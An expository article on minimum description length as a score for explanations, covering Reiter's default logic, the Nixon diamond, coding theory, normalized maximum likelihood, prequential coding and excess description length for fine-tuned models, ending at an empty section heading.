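# Description length and compression as a measure of how good an explanation is

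## Rival explanations and the idea of counting bits

Description length is the number of bits (binary digits) needed to state something in a fixed language or code. Several fields use it to score explanations. The score is the number of bits needed to state an explanation plus the number needed to state whatever it leaves open, and the best explanation has the smallest total. Statisticians call this the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed in a series of papers from 1978 onward. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* traces its roots to Kolmogorov complexity, a notion from the 1960s that defines the complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. More recently, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organization, proposed a related score for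 explanations of what a neural network does.

Two explanations can fit the same facts. If the streets are wet this morning, it may have rained, or street cleaners may have come through. Dry rooftops would make rain unlikely. Often no such evidence is available, and people choose the explanation that seems simpler or more natural to them. Because these judgments differ from person to person, a rule that did not depend on taste would be useful. The logics that researchers built for this kind of reasoning around 1980 show how hard it is to find one.

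### Default logic

Most people who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, then take it back when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) proposed a formal system for such conclusions, treating them as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn.

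The system adds default rules to ordinary logic. A default rule has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. Anyone who believes the prerequisite may believe the conclusion, as long as the justification is consistent with their other beliefs. For "birds fly", the prerequisite is that x is a bird, and the justification and conclusion are both that x flies. Reiter used the term "normal defaults" for rules whose justification and conclusion are the same. A default theory is a set of hard facts and a set of default rules that fill the gaps the facts leave.

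A default rule may pass the consistency test early on and fail it later, once other rules have added their conclusions. Reiter dealt with this by defining an extension, which is one consistent set of conclusions that a default theory permits. Roughly, an extension contains only the hard facts, everything that follows from its members by classical logic, and the conclusion of every default rule whose prerequisite it contains and whose justification it does not contradict. The definition is circular because testing the justifications requires the whole set, so in practice one guesses a set and then checks it.

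Some theories have no extension. One example is a theory whose only rule permits the conclusion "not A" whenever A is consistent with one's beliefs. Applying the rule makes A inconsistent with those beliefs, so the rule is no longer justified, but if it isn't applied, its condition holds and it must be. Theories with only normal defaults always have at least one extension, but they may have several, and these may contradict one another.

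### The Nixon diamond

The standard example of such a conflict has two facts and two rules. Nixon is a Quaker, and Nixon is a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists, and Republicans typically are not. (The name "Nixon diamond" comes from the shape of the diagram.)

If we apply the Quaker rule first, we conclude that Nixon is a pacifist, since nothing in the facts contradicts this. The Republican rule can then no longer apply, because its justification, that Nixon is not a pacifist, contradicts that conclusion. The resulting set passes Reiter's check, so it is an extension. Starting with the Republican rule gives a different extension, in which Nixon is not a pacifist. Applying neither rule does not give an extension, because both rules would still be applicable.

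Default logic does not rank the two. In *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* (1980), Reiter and Criscuolo called it a fundamental premise of the logic that any extension is an acceptable set of beliefs about the world. Later logicians distinguished credulous reasoners, who treat a conclusion as permissible if some extension contains it, from skeptical reasoners, who accept only what every extension contains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), neither reasoner has logical grounds to prefer one conclusion about Nixon to the other.

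Reiter and Criscuolo considered John, who is both a Quaker and a Republican, and thought it sensible to assume nothing about his views on war. They got this result by rewriting the rules. Under the new rules, a Republican is assumed not to be a pacifist if one can consistently suppose he is not a Quaker, and a Quaker is assumed to be a pacifist if one can consistently suppose he is not a Republican. Neither rule applies to John. This works only because someone looked at the case, decided what the answer should be, and edited the rules to produce it.

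Part of the problem is that the rules, by design, contain no numbers. Reiter and Criscuolo distinguished two senses of "most". "Most voters prefer Carter" is purely statistical, and nobody would assume from it that a particular voter, Maureen, prefers Carter. "Most birds fly" also describes the normal or prototypical bird, and people do assume that a given bird flies. Default logic represents only the prototypical sense. A default theory therefore cannot record whether 60 percent of Quakers are pacifists or 99 percent, although the figure affects how likely it is that Nixon is one.

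### Specificity and priorities

Later work added ways of breaking ties. The most popular is the specificity principle, which says that a rule about a narrower class overrides a conflicting rule about a wider one. For example, penguins are birds, and birds fly, but penguins do not. Written naively in default logic, these statements give a penguin two extensions, one in which it flies and one in which it does not. Specificity keeps only the second. Default logic has no built-in specificity principle, and Delgrande and Schaub complained in *Compiling Specificity into Approaches to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1996) that users had to "hand-code" it. The philosopher John Horty has explored another remedy, which is to give the rules priorities, so that a higher-priority rule overrides a lower one whatever the reason for its rank.

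Critics asked where the priorities come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* discusses circumscription, a rival logic that assumes as few abnormal things as possible. It calls the priority rules that people added to circumscription "ad hoc and exogenous" because they do not follow from the logic's own definition of consequence. The entry also reports Wolfgang Spohn's objection that the philosopher John Pollock, in his theory of defeasible reasoning, had no standard except ad hoc intuitions about how a reasonable person would respond to each case. It adds that this objection applies equally to default logic.

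This is somewhat too harsh on specificity, because Delgrande and Schaub showed how to compute it from the rules themselves. Their method finds the smallest sets of rules that conflict, uses a system of Judea Pearl's to determine which rules in each set are more specific, and rewrites the less specific ones so that the more specific ones take precedence. Nobody has to stipulate that rules about penguins override rules about birds. Delgrande and Schaub intended the method to leave the Nixon diamond unresolved, and it does, since neither Quakers nor Republicans are a special case of the other.

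People also disagree about how far specific information should override general information. Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, in *A Clash of Intuitions*, compared several systems for reasoning about classes with exceptions. In one example, elephants are gray, royal elephants are an exception, and Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant. Under a rule due to Erik Sandewall, the information about royal elephants prevails, so Clyde is not gray, which seems right. In another example with the same structure, men typically drink beer, marines are typically men, chaplains are typically men who do not drink beer, and George is a marine chaplain. Sandewall's rule implies that George does not drink beer, but most readers will feel less sure of that. Touretzky and colleagues observed that the most relevant missing fact is the rate of beer drinking among marines. If it is far higher than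 the rate of abstention among chaplains, it is better to assume that George drinks.

The two diagrams have the same pattern of links, so a rule based only on that pattern must treat Clyde and George the same way. Distinguishing them requires frequencies, and a scoring rule must take these into account to do better than default logic.

Another difficulty is that conclusions can depend on how the information is worded. Some later systems, including one based on maximum entropy, allow the conclusion that Jon, a short Swede, is fair, given the two rules that Swedes are normally fair and that Swedes are normally tall. Replacing these with the logically equivalent single rule that Swedes are normally both tall and fair removes that conclusion. Counting bits runs into a version of the same problem.

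### What a bit measures

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each possible message. Suppose the messages a, b and c have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. This is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split any run of codewords without commas. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, the string 010 could mean either a followed by b or c followed by a.

The prefix condition limits how many short codewords there can be. Consider all binary strings of some great length. Half of them begin with 0, a quarter with 10 and a quarter with 11. In general a codeword of length L is the beginning of a fraction 2^(−L) of all long strings, and in a prefix code no string begins with two different codewords. The fractions therefore cannot add up to more than 1:

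Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies it belongs to some prefix code. The code above reaches the limit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so a shorter codeword for b would have to come at the expense of a or c.

Probabilities also add up to 1, which links them to code lengths. Setting 2^(−L) equal to a probability p and solving for L gives a length of log2(1/p). An event of probability 1/2 therefore gets one bit, and an event of probability 1/4 gets two.

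These lengths also give the shortest average message. If a turns up half the time and b and c a quarter of the time each, the code above uses 1.5 bits per message on average. Swapping the codewords of a and b raises the average to 1.75. When the probabilities are correct, no prefix code can have an average length below the average of log2(1/p). The formula usually doesn't give a whole number, but Grünwald ignores the rounding because it adds at most one bit to the total when a long sequence is coded as a single message. MDL also uses only the code lengths and never sends the message.

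Code length can therefore measure how badly an explanation fits. An event that the explanation made certain takes zero bits to encode. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin take ten bits, a one-in-a-million event takes about twenty, and an event that the explanation ruled out would need an infinitely long code. The code lengths of independent events add because their probabilities multiply.

The proposal is that the best explanation minimizes the sum of its own length and the length of what it leaves unexplained. In the earliest version of MDL, these are the two parts of a message. Suppose one explanation gives the observed facts a probability of 1/1024 and a more elaborate rival gives them 1/2. The rival saves nine bits on the facts, so it wins if stating it takes fewer than nine extra bits.

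Such savings are meaningful because large ones are hard to get by luck. Short codewords are scarce, so no code can compress most data by much. If a fair coin produces the data, the chance that a code saves more than 20 bits is below one in a million. This argument holds only if the code was fixed before anyone saw the data. Grünwald points out that one can always design a code afterward that encodes the observed sequence as "1".

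### Explanations that estimate

Besides rules and hypotheses about data, researchers have proposed counting bits for heuristic explanations, which are arguments that estimate a quantity by assuming no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) noted that such arguments often give reasonable estimates, although no formal framework existed for representing or checking them. A small example from ARC amounts to summing twenty decimal digits. With no information about the digits, one estimates each as 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, and the sum as 90. An argument that one digit is 5 moves the estimate to 90.5, an argument that another is 4 brings it back to 90, and twenty such arguments, one for each digit, give the exact answer. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic estimate can be overturned by later information, much as the belief that Tweety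 flies can, but the estimate is a number. ARC wants explanations like this for the behavior of neural networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as a mathematical kind of explanation instead of one in natural language. ARC calls its method of scoring these explanations in bits surprise accounting.

For both hypotheses and heuristic explanations, one question is whether the rival with the fewest bits also predicts better or comes closer to how the thing works. The other question is who chooses the code. The probabilities a hypothesis assigns to the data determine how many bits the data take, but not how many the hypothesis itself takes. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another.

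## How minimum description length scores a hypothesis

In a two-part code, the score of a hypothesis H on data D is the length of the whole message:

L(H) + L(D given H)

where L is a length in bits. Chris Wallace and David Boulton published the first method of this kind in 1968, ten years before Rissanen's first paper on MDL, and their approach became known as minimum message length. According to Grünwald, Rissanen knew of Wallace's work by the time he published but developed his own ideas mostly independently, drawing more on Kolmogorov complexity and on Hirotugu Akaike's method for choosing among statistical models.

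### A thousand coin tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses, and a sender wants to tell a receiver the exact sequence. If they assume a fair coin, each toss takes one bit, so the message is 1,000 bits long.

Now suppose the hypothesis is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Encoding a head then takes log2(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and encoding a tail takes log2(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits. The 900 heads take 137 bits and the 100 tails take 332, for a total of 469 bits.

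The receiver also has to learn the 0.9. The number of heads could be anything from 0 to 1,000, so stating the observed frequency exactly takes log2(1,001), or about 10 bits. But if the sender and receiver agree in advance on 32 evenly spaced probabilities, naming one takes 5 bits. The nearest to 0.9 is about 0.89, and using it adds only 0.7 bits to the encoding of the tosses. The whole message is then 474.7 bits long. In general, the best spacing for n tosses is proportional to 1/√n, because n tosses are too few to reliably distinguish probabilities that are much closer than that. Stating one parameter therefore takes roughly ½ log2 n bits.

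At the other extreme, the hypothesis could be the list of tosses itself. It gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, so the second part of the message is empty. But the list takes 1,000 bits to state, so the total is no shorter than for the fair coin. The fair coin is too vague, because it spreads its probability evenly over all 2^1000 possible sequences. The list overfits, because it copies the accidents of the data along with the pattern.

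The score also penalizes milder overfitting. A hypothesis might use one probability of heads after a head and another after a tail. If the tosses are independent, the second parameter can only fit chance fluctuations. It shortens the encoding of the data by about 0.7 bits on average but takes about 5 bits to state. If the tosses depend on each other, the saving grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the bits needed to state the parameter grow only with the logarithm of that number. With enough tosses, the richer hypothesis therefore gives the shorter total description. For this reason Grünwald describes MDL's preference for simplicity as a strategy for small samples rather than a belief that the world is simple.

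### The code for hypotheses

The probabilities in a hypothesis determine the length of the second part of the message, but the length of the first part depends on the code the sender and receiver choose. They did not have to use 32 evenly spaced probabilities, and could have given 0.9 a codeword of one bit or of 50 bits.

The choice of code for stating the hypothesis hardly matters with 1,000 tosses and more than 500 bits to save, but it matters with small samples. Suppose 14 of 20 tosses are heads. Encoding the tosses takes 20 bits with a fair coin as the hypothesis and 17.6 bits with a coin that has a 0.7 probability of heads, a saving of 2.4 bits. The biased coin therefore gives the shorter total description if the code states 0.7 in two bits, but not if it takes three.

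Grünwald reports that for many kinds of hypotheses, the method will eventually select the true one with any code that stays the same for all sample sizes, if the truth is among the candidates and has a finite codeword. The result doesn't specify how many observations this takes. He calls this version of the method "crude" MDL because it has no principle for designing the code.

People who apply two-part codes to neural networks face the same choice. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built by hand a small recurrent network that correctly handles strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and tested it with up to 1,500 of each letter. The best network they trained in the usual way first failed at 73. They then checked whether the hand-built network was an optimum of various training objectives.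 It was not an optimum of prediction error alone, or of prediction error plus either of two standard penalties on large weights, but it was when they replaced those penalties with the network's description length.

To measure that length, they had to invent a code for weights. They wrote each weight as a fraction and encoded its sign, numerator and denominator, with longer codewords for larger integers. Under this code, 2/5 takes 13 bits, while the nearly equal 201/500 takes 37. This fits their view that a very specific number, even a small one, contains more information than a round one. But the code was their choice, and a different one, such as a code based on decimal digits, would rank some weights differently.

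### Normalized maximum likelihood

Rissanen's later work avoids the problem with what Grünwald calls refined MDL, which uses a single code for a whole model class instead of encoding individual hypotheses. A model class is a set of hypotheses of the same form, such as all coins with a fixed probability of heads. The code should compress every sequence nearly as well as the member of the class that fits that sequence best.

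No code can match the best member exactly on every sequence. With two tosses, the coin that best fits two heads always lands heads, so it gives that sequence a probability of 1, and the same is true of two tails. The coin that best fits one head and one tail is fair, and it gives each of the two possible orders a probability of 1/4. These four probabilities add up to 2.5, but the Kraft inequality allows at most 1. Dividing each by 2.5 brings the total to 1, giving two heads and two tails a probability of 0.4 each and the mixed sequences 0.1 each. The code for each sequence is then log2 2.5, or about 1.3, bits longer than it would be under the coin that fits that sequence best.

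This is the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution. Let θ̂(x) be the parameter value that gives the data x the highest probability. Then

P_NML(x) = P(x | θ̂(x)) / Σ P(y | θ̂(y))

where the sum runs over every sequence y that could have occurred. Taking logarithms gives the code length:

log2(1 / P(x | θ̂(x))) + log2 Σ P(y | θ̂(y))

The first term measures how badly the best member of the class fits the data. The second term is the complexity of the class, which is the same whatever the data are. A class that contains a close fit for many different sequences has a high complexity, so a close fit to the actual data counts for less.

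The argument for this particular code uses the idea of regret, which is the number of extra bits a code needs for a sequence compared with the best member of the class in hindsight. Under NML the regret is equal for all sequences. Any other code has to give at least one sequence a lower probability than NML does, because its probabilities cannot add up to more than 1 either. Its regret on that sequence is higher. NML is therefore the only code with the smallest possible worst-case regret, as Yuri Shtarkov proved in 1987. With two tosses, for example, a code that treats all four sequences alike has no regret on the mixed ones but a regret of 2 bits on two heads. (Wallace's minimum message length has a different aim. It minimizes the average length of the message, with the average taken over the user's own prior beliefs.)

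Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, write out the sum for n tosses of a coin, with h standing for the number of heads and C(n, h) for the number of sequences with h heads:

Σ C(n, h) (h/n)^h ((n − h)/n)^(n − h), for h from 0 to n

For 1,000 tosses the sum is about 40, so the complexity of the class is log2 40, or 5.3 bits. The sequence with 900 heads has a total description length of 469.0 + 5.3 = 474.3 bits. Grünwald interprets the 40 as roughly the number of hypotheses, here different coins, that one can tell apart with 1,000 tosses.

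For large samples and well-behaved classes, a formula approximates the complexity:

(k/2) log2(n/2π) + log2 ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ

Here k is the number of parameters and I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as the parameters change. For the coin the integral equals π, and the formula again gives 5.3 bits. (Grünwald's tutorial uses the reciprocal of the correct Fisher information in this example, and so arrives at only 2.3 bits.)

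The integral depends on the form of the class as well as its size. Psychologists have two rival laws for how perceived brightness depends on light intensity. Stevens's law is a power function and Fechner's is logarithmic, and each has two free parameters. Grünwald describes an experiment in which In Jae Myung and colleagues generated many small samples from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each. Stevens's law still fitted better 67 percent of the time. It is more flexible and has a higher NML complexity, so when the two laws fit equally well, refined MDL selects Fechner's.

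### Bayes, BIC and prediction

Several other methods give nearly the same total for the 1,000 tosses.

| Method | Total bits |
|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000 |
| List of the tosses | 1,000 |
| Two-part code with 32 probabilities | 474.7 |
| Normalized maximum likelihood | 474.3 |
| Bayesian average, uniform prior | 474.4 |
| Bayesian average, Jeffreys prior | 474.3 |
| BIC | 474.0 |
| Sequential prediction | 474.3 |

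A Bayesian gives each parameter value a prior probability and averages the probabilities that these values assign to the data, weighted by the prior. The result is called the marginal likelihood, and like any probability it has a code length. This length is never greater than that of a two-part code based on the same prior, since the two-part code uses only one term of the average. For many standard classes, the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to √|I(θ)|, makes the Bayesian and NML code lengths indistinguishable in large samples.

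The prior still has a different meaning in each approach. In MDL it is only a means to short codes, whereas for a Bayesian it expresses belief, which is awkward when one knows that every hypothesis in the class is false.

BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, is a cruder approximation that Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. It adds (k/2) log2 n bits to the code length under the best-fitting member. Rissanen arrived at the same expression that year in his first paper on MDL, so people sometimes equate the two methods. BIC omits the integral, so it assigns Stevens's and Fechner's laws the same complexity. It is also unreliable when the number of parameters is not small compared with the number of observations.

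The last method in the table, prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential"), sends no parameter. The sender and receiver predict each toss from the earlier ones, and the prediction determines how the toss is encoded. A good rule for coins is to set the probability of heads to (heads so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1). The first toss takes one bit. If it is a head, the probability of another head becomes 0.75, so a second head takes 0.4 bits. By the end, each head takes about 0.15 bits. The total is 474.3 bits whatever the order of the tosses, and it matches the Jeffreys figure exactly because the rule is equivalent to using that prior. Without the ½ and the 1, heads would have probability zero after two tails, and a head on the third toss would need infinitely many bits.

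Any probability distribution over sequences corresponds to a prediction strategy of this kind, and vice versa. Choosing the model class with the shortest code therefore means choosing the one that has best predicted each item in the data from the items before it. This is similar to cross-validation, in which statisticians test a model on data they held back, and it helps explain why MDL resists overfitting.

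### Excess description length

Prequential coding suits neural networks because it doesn't require encoding billions of weights. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use it to study whether fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a particular task) brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. This matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that is already there.

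Their measure is easiest to picture with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who start with identical copies of a model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes each answer using the model's current prediction, Bob decodes it, and both update their copies in the same way. At the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice. Excess description length (EDL) is the number of bits Alice sent, minus the number that the final model would need for an equal number of new answers:

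EDL = (prequential code length of n answers) − n × (test loss of the final model)

If a coin has a 0.9 probability of heads and a sample of 1,000 tosses contains 900 heads, the prequential code takes 474.3 bits to encode the sample. The final predictor needs about 469.0 bits to encode 1,000 new tosses. The difference, 5.3 bits, is the EDL, which measures what the predictor learned about the coin, while the other 469 bits are due to chance.

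Suppose two models are each fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with four options. Both start by guessing, at 2 bits per answer, and finish at 0.5 bits. If one drops to 0.5 bits after 20 questions, its EDL is 20 × 1.5 = 30 bits. If the other drops after 800, its EDL is 1,200 bits. The first result suggests that the model already had the ability, and the second that training had to supply it. Accuracy before and after training would not distinguish the two cases. However, Donoway and colleagues point out that some of the early bits may come from learning the answer format.

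Random answers give an EDL near zero because they contain nothing that helps with new questions. Donoway and colleagues proved that EDL is not negative on average as long as no training step is expected to make the model worse on new data. Training for too long can break that condition. EDL also depends on the starting model, the training algorithm and the order of the examples, so it measures what a particular learner extracted from the data, not a property of the data alone.

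### What remains a choice

Refined MDL needs less from its users than default logic, where someone has to supply the priorities that decide between conflicting rules. Once users choose a finite list of model classes, each with a finite complexity, NML determines every code length. This part of the score doesn't depend on notation, so the lengths stay the same if one describes coins by their odds instead of their probabilities.

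NML scores the classes it is given evenly, but it does not find new ones. Suppose 1,000 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. Half of them are heads, so the class of coins needs 1,000 bits plus 5.3 for complexity. Another one-parameter class describes each toss by the probability that it repeats the one before. Its complexity is also about 5.3 bits, and with one bit for the first toss it encodes the whole sequence in just over 6 bits. Someone who had considered only the class of coins would not learn from its NML score that this shorter encoding exists. Rissanen accepted this limitation. In his view, noise is whatever a given class fails to compress, and one can never rule out that some other class would compress it.

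Grünwald also points out that these two classes are subsets of a larger class in which each toss may depend on the previous one in any way. Anyone searching the larger class has to divide it into simpler and more complex parts, and MDL provides no rule for doing so. He argues that every method for choosing both a class and its parameters has this problem, and that treating all the hypotheses in a huge class alike leads back to overfitting.

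The analyst has to make further choices when the complexity is infinite, as it is even for a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The usual remedy is a luckiness function, which gives some parameter values an advantage. Grünwald and Roos say that this function is often partly subjective, although they recommend defaults, such as using the first few observations to set it.

Long lists of classes also need a code of their own. Suppose a statistician has 100 variables that might help predict an outcome, and each subset defines a class. One natural code first gives the number of variables in the subset and then identifies them. A subset of 3 variables takes 24 bits and a subset of 50 takes 103. Grünwald and Roos stress that a statistician can use this code without believing that only a few variables matter. The statistician only hopes that a few will predict well enough, and if they don't,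 the method needs more data before it does well.

### When no hypothesis is right

MDL does not assume that any of its hypotheses is true, which Rissanen saw as one of its main strengths. Grünwald and Langford showed in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that MDL can still fail when none of them is true. They constructed a problem in which a bad hypothesis gives the shortest description of the data, no matter how much data there is.

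The hypotheses are classifiers, rules that assign each input one of two labels. In one version of the problem, a single good classifier is wrong on 20 percent of inputs, and infinitely many bad ones are each wrong on 30 percent. The bad classifiers are always right on the 40 percent of inputs that are easy, and guess independently of one another on the 60 percent that are hard.

About 600 of 1,000 examples are hard. A given bad classifier has a 2^(−600) chance of guessing all of them correctly, but there are infinitely many bad classifiers, and one of the first 2^600 or so probably will. If the code names the kth classifier in about log2 k bits, naming that one takes about 600 bits, and there are no errors to list. The good classifier takes few bits to name, but specifying which 200 examples it got wrong takes about 717 bits. The bad classifier therefore has the shorter total description,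 even though it is wrong on 30 percent of new inputs.

More data does not help. With 10,000 examples the totals are about 6,000 and 7,200 bits, and minimum description length still selects a bad classifier, though a different one. The error rates can differ by as much as 16 percentage points, and a Bayesian who averages over all the classifiers has the same problem.

The reason is that the code assumes a classifier is equally likely to be wrong on every input, which is false here. If the assumption held for one of the classifiers, both methods would converge on it, almost regardless of how the code named the classifiers. When the assumption fails, the code matters even with unlimited data. If naming the kth classifier took 2 log2 k bits, for instance, the lucky one would cost 1,200 bits and lose. (Grünwald and Langford could still produce failures with codes like this, but only in problems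 where the best classifier is more accurate.)

The construction is artificial. It requires an extremely rich set of classifiers and a code that assigns fairly short codewords to classifiers late in the list. The problem disappears if the set is simple enough. It is less clear whether failures in practice have the same cause. Michael Kearns and colleagues found in 1997 that a two-part code performed badly on a classification task, but Wallace and others later got good results on that task with a different code for the hypotheses.

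Grünwald and Langford also described a method that does converge on the best classifier. It minimizes an upper bound on the error rate:

error rate on the sample + √((ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / 2m)

where m is the number of examples and ln(1/P(c)) is the length of the classifier's name in natural units, which are about 1.44 bits each. In the example with 1,000 inputs the lucky classifier scores about 0.46 and the good one about 0.26, so the good one wins. A long name still counts against a classifier, but the score is no longer the length of a message. Grünwald says much the same of two earlier repairs, by Andrew Barron and Kenji Yamanishi, which avoid the failure but have no natural interpretation as codes.

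Grünwald and Roos point to another remedy, varying the "learning rate", a factor that multiplies the data's share of the total. A factor of 0.8 shrinks the good classifier's 717 bits to 574, below the 600 needed to name the lucky one, but this remedy also requires choosing the factor.

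## Scoring conflicting default rules in bits

Default logic permits one extension in which a penguin flies and another in which it does not. It also permits one in which Nixon is a pacifist and another in which he is not. Counting bits easily settles the penguin case, but it can settle the Nixon case only when there are data on people like him.

### Birds and penguins

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a list of 1,000 birds and their species, and the sender wants to tell the receiver which ones fly. The 50 penguins on the list don't fly, and all the other birds do.

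The two need a language for rules. Suppose theirs has 64 words for classes and properties, so naming one takes 6 bits. A rule then takes 13 bits: 6 for a class, 6 for a property, and 1 to show whether members of the class have the property or lack it. If two rules conflict, the later one in the message overrides the earlier one. The message ends with a list of the birds the rules get wrong.

The rule "birds fly" is wrong about 50 of 1,000 birds. There are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 birds from 1,000, so identifying the exceptions takes 282 bits. Adding the rule "penguins do not fly" takes 13 bits and makes that list of exceptions unnecessary.

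| Message | Rules | Exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Birds fly" | 13 | 282 | 295 |
| "Birds fly", then "penguins do not fly" | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| "Penguins do not fly", then "birds fly" | 26 | 282 | 308 |

(Each message also has to give the number of exceptions, but this takes the same 10 bits every time.)

The last two messages contain the same rules in a different order. If "birds fly" comes second, it overrides the penguin rule wherever that rule applies, and the 50 exceptions return. The preference for the more specific rule therefore follows from the score and needs no separate stipulation.

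The choice of language makes little difference here. With a million words instead of 64, a rule would take 41 bits, and the two rules in the right order would still give the shorter description, at 82 bits against 323. The language matters more when there are few penguins. In the 64-word language, listing one flightless bird takes 10 bits, less than the 13 for a rule, but listing two takes 19. The penguin rule therefore shortens the description once there are two penguins in the small language, but only once there are five in the large one.

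The score can also conflict with the specificity principle. Suppose the penguin rule were mistaken and 45 of the 50 penguins flew. "Birds fly" alone would then have five exceptions, for a total of 56 bits. Adding the penguin rule and letting it prevail, as the specificity principle requires, would leave 45 exceptions and raise the total to 287 bits.

### The Nixon diamond with and without data

The rules about Quakers and Republicans are weaker, so suppose that each holds with probability 0.9. As with the biased coin, encoding a person takes 0.15 bits if they fit the prevailing rule and 3.32 bits if they don't.

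Now suppose the data include 20 Republican Quakers, 16 of them pacifists. Encoding these 20 people takes 15.7 bits if the Quaker rule prevails and 53.8 bits if the Republican rule does. Everyone else takes the same number of bits either way, so choosing the Quaker rule makes the total 38 bits shorter, and the best guess is that Nixon is a pacifist.

If the 20 had split evenly, either ordering would take 34.7 bits. A third rule, that Republican Quakers are as likely to be pacifists as not, would reduce this to 20 bits, so it would be worth adding if it took 14 bits or fewer to state. Reiter and Criscuolo had to rewrite the rules to get this answer for John, but here it would come from the data.

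But if the data include no Republican Quakers, the two orderings encode everyone identically. The rules are equally long in either order, so the orderings tie. A sender could break the tie by adopting a code with a shorter codeword for one ordering, but that would just be another way of stipulating which rule takes priority.

Knowing the exact rates does not remove the difficulty. Suppose 50 percent of all people, 99 percent of Quakers and 40 percent of Republicans are pacifists. The odds of being a pacifist are then 99 to 1 for a Quaker and 2 to 3 for a Republican. Multiplying them gives odds of 66 to 1 that Nixon is a pacifist, but this is valid only if being a Quaker and being a Republican are independent, both among pacifists and among everyone else. Testing that assumption requires data on people who are both Quakers and Republicans.

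The score does better than default logic in these examples because it ranks rules against data, while a default logic has only the rules and a few facts about the individual in question. *A Logic for Default Reasoning* was about people who believe that birds fly, most of whom have never collected data on birds. *Evaluating Defaults* criticizes as circular the practice of adjusting rules until they give the desired conclusion, and calls for an "independent measure of validity" for default rules and extensions. Code length is such a measure when there are data on the disputed cases.

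### Numbers computed from the rules

Some earlier methods computed numbers for default rules from the rules alone. One is System Z, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1990. Goldszmidt and Pearl explain it in terms of degrees of surprise in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (1996). Each possible situation gets a whole-number rank. Rank 0 is normal, and a situation of rank n has a probability of roughly ε^n, where ε is a very small number. A rank is therefore a code length in coarse units of log2(1/ε) bits. If ε were one in a thousand, each unit of rank would be about 10 bits.

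The rule "birds fly" requires every situation with a flightless bird to rank at least one step above the most normal situation with a bird. Many rankings meet such requirements, and System Z uses the one that gives every situation the lowest rank possible.

To rank situations, one first sorts the rules into layers. Suppose the rules are that birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. An ordinary flying bird with wings conforms to the first two rules without breaking the others, so those two go in layer 0. A penguin cannot conform to either penguin rule without breaking some other rule, so the penguin rules go in layer 1. The rank of a situation is one more than the highest layer among the rules it breaks. A flightless penguin breaks "birds fly" and has rank 1. A flying penguin breaks a penguin rule and has rank 2, so the conclusion is that penguins do not fly.

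However, System Z cannot conclude that penguins have wings. A flightless penguin already has rank 1, and removing its wings only breaks another rule in layer 0, so the rank stays the same. Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl (1990), in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, fixed this by adding up the weights of all the rules a situation breaks. They considered the probability distributions in which each rule holds with probability at least 1 − ε, and chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most spread out. As ε shrinks, a situation's rank in this distribution becomes the sum of those weights.

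The weights also come from the rules. When it is possible to break each rule without breaking any other, the weight of a rule is

1 + (cost of the cheapest situation that conforms to the rule)

where only situations to which the rule applies count. An ordinary bird conforms to both bird rules at no cost, so these have weight 1. The cheapest situation that conforms to "penguins do not fly" is a winged, flightless penguin, which breaks "birds fly" at a cost of 1, so the penguin rule has weight 2. The same is true of "penguins are birds". A winged penguin that cannot fly now costs 1 and a wingless one costs 2, so the method concludes that penguins have wings.

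This method gives the Quaker rule and the Republican rule a weight of 1 each. Nixon has to break one of them, so the result is again a tie. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* points out that the method uses the same ε for every rule, so a rule with few exceptions gets no extra weight. Goldszmidt and Pearl later let users attach a strength to each rule. A stronger Quaker rule would lead to the conclusion that Nixon is a pacifist, but they describe the strength as an optional feature for the person who writes the rule, so that person would again be supplying the priority.

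The method can also produce a tie where people see none. Suppose someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. Loaded guns normally stay loaded, and living people normally stay alive. If Fred dies, his death breaks the second rule. If the gun somehow became unloaded and Fred survives, that breaks the first rule instead, and the method scores both outcomes equally. Most people expect Fred to die because they know that bullets kill. Goldszmidt and colleagues called this insensitivity to causes the main weakness of their approach.

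They also acknowledged that the method is sensitive to wording, as in the example of Jon, the short Swede. They suggested that this might be useful, since people may state two rules when they regard two properties as independent and one rule when they regard them as related. Data on individual Swedes would show whether the properties are related, however the rules are worded. If short Swedes are less often fair than tall ones, a hypothesis that includes the connection will encode a large enough sample in fewer bits.

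### Costs for assumptions

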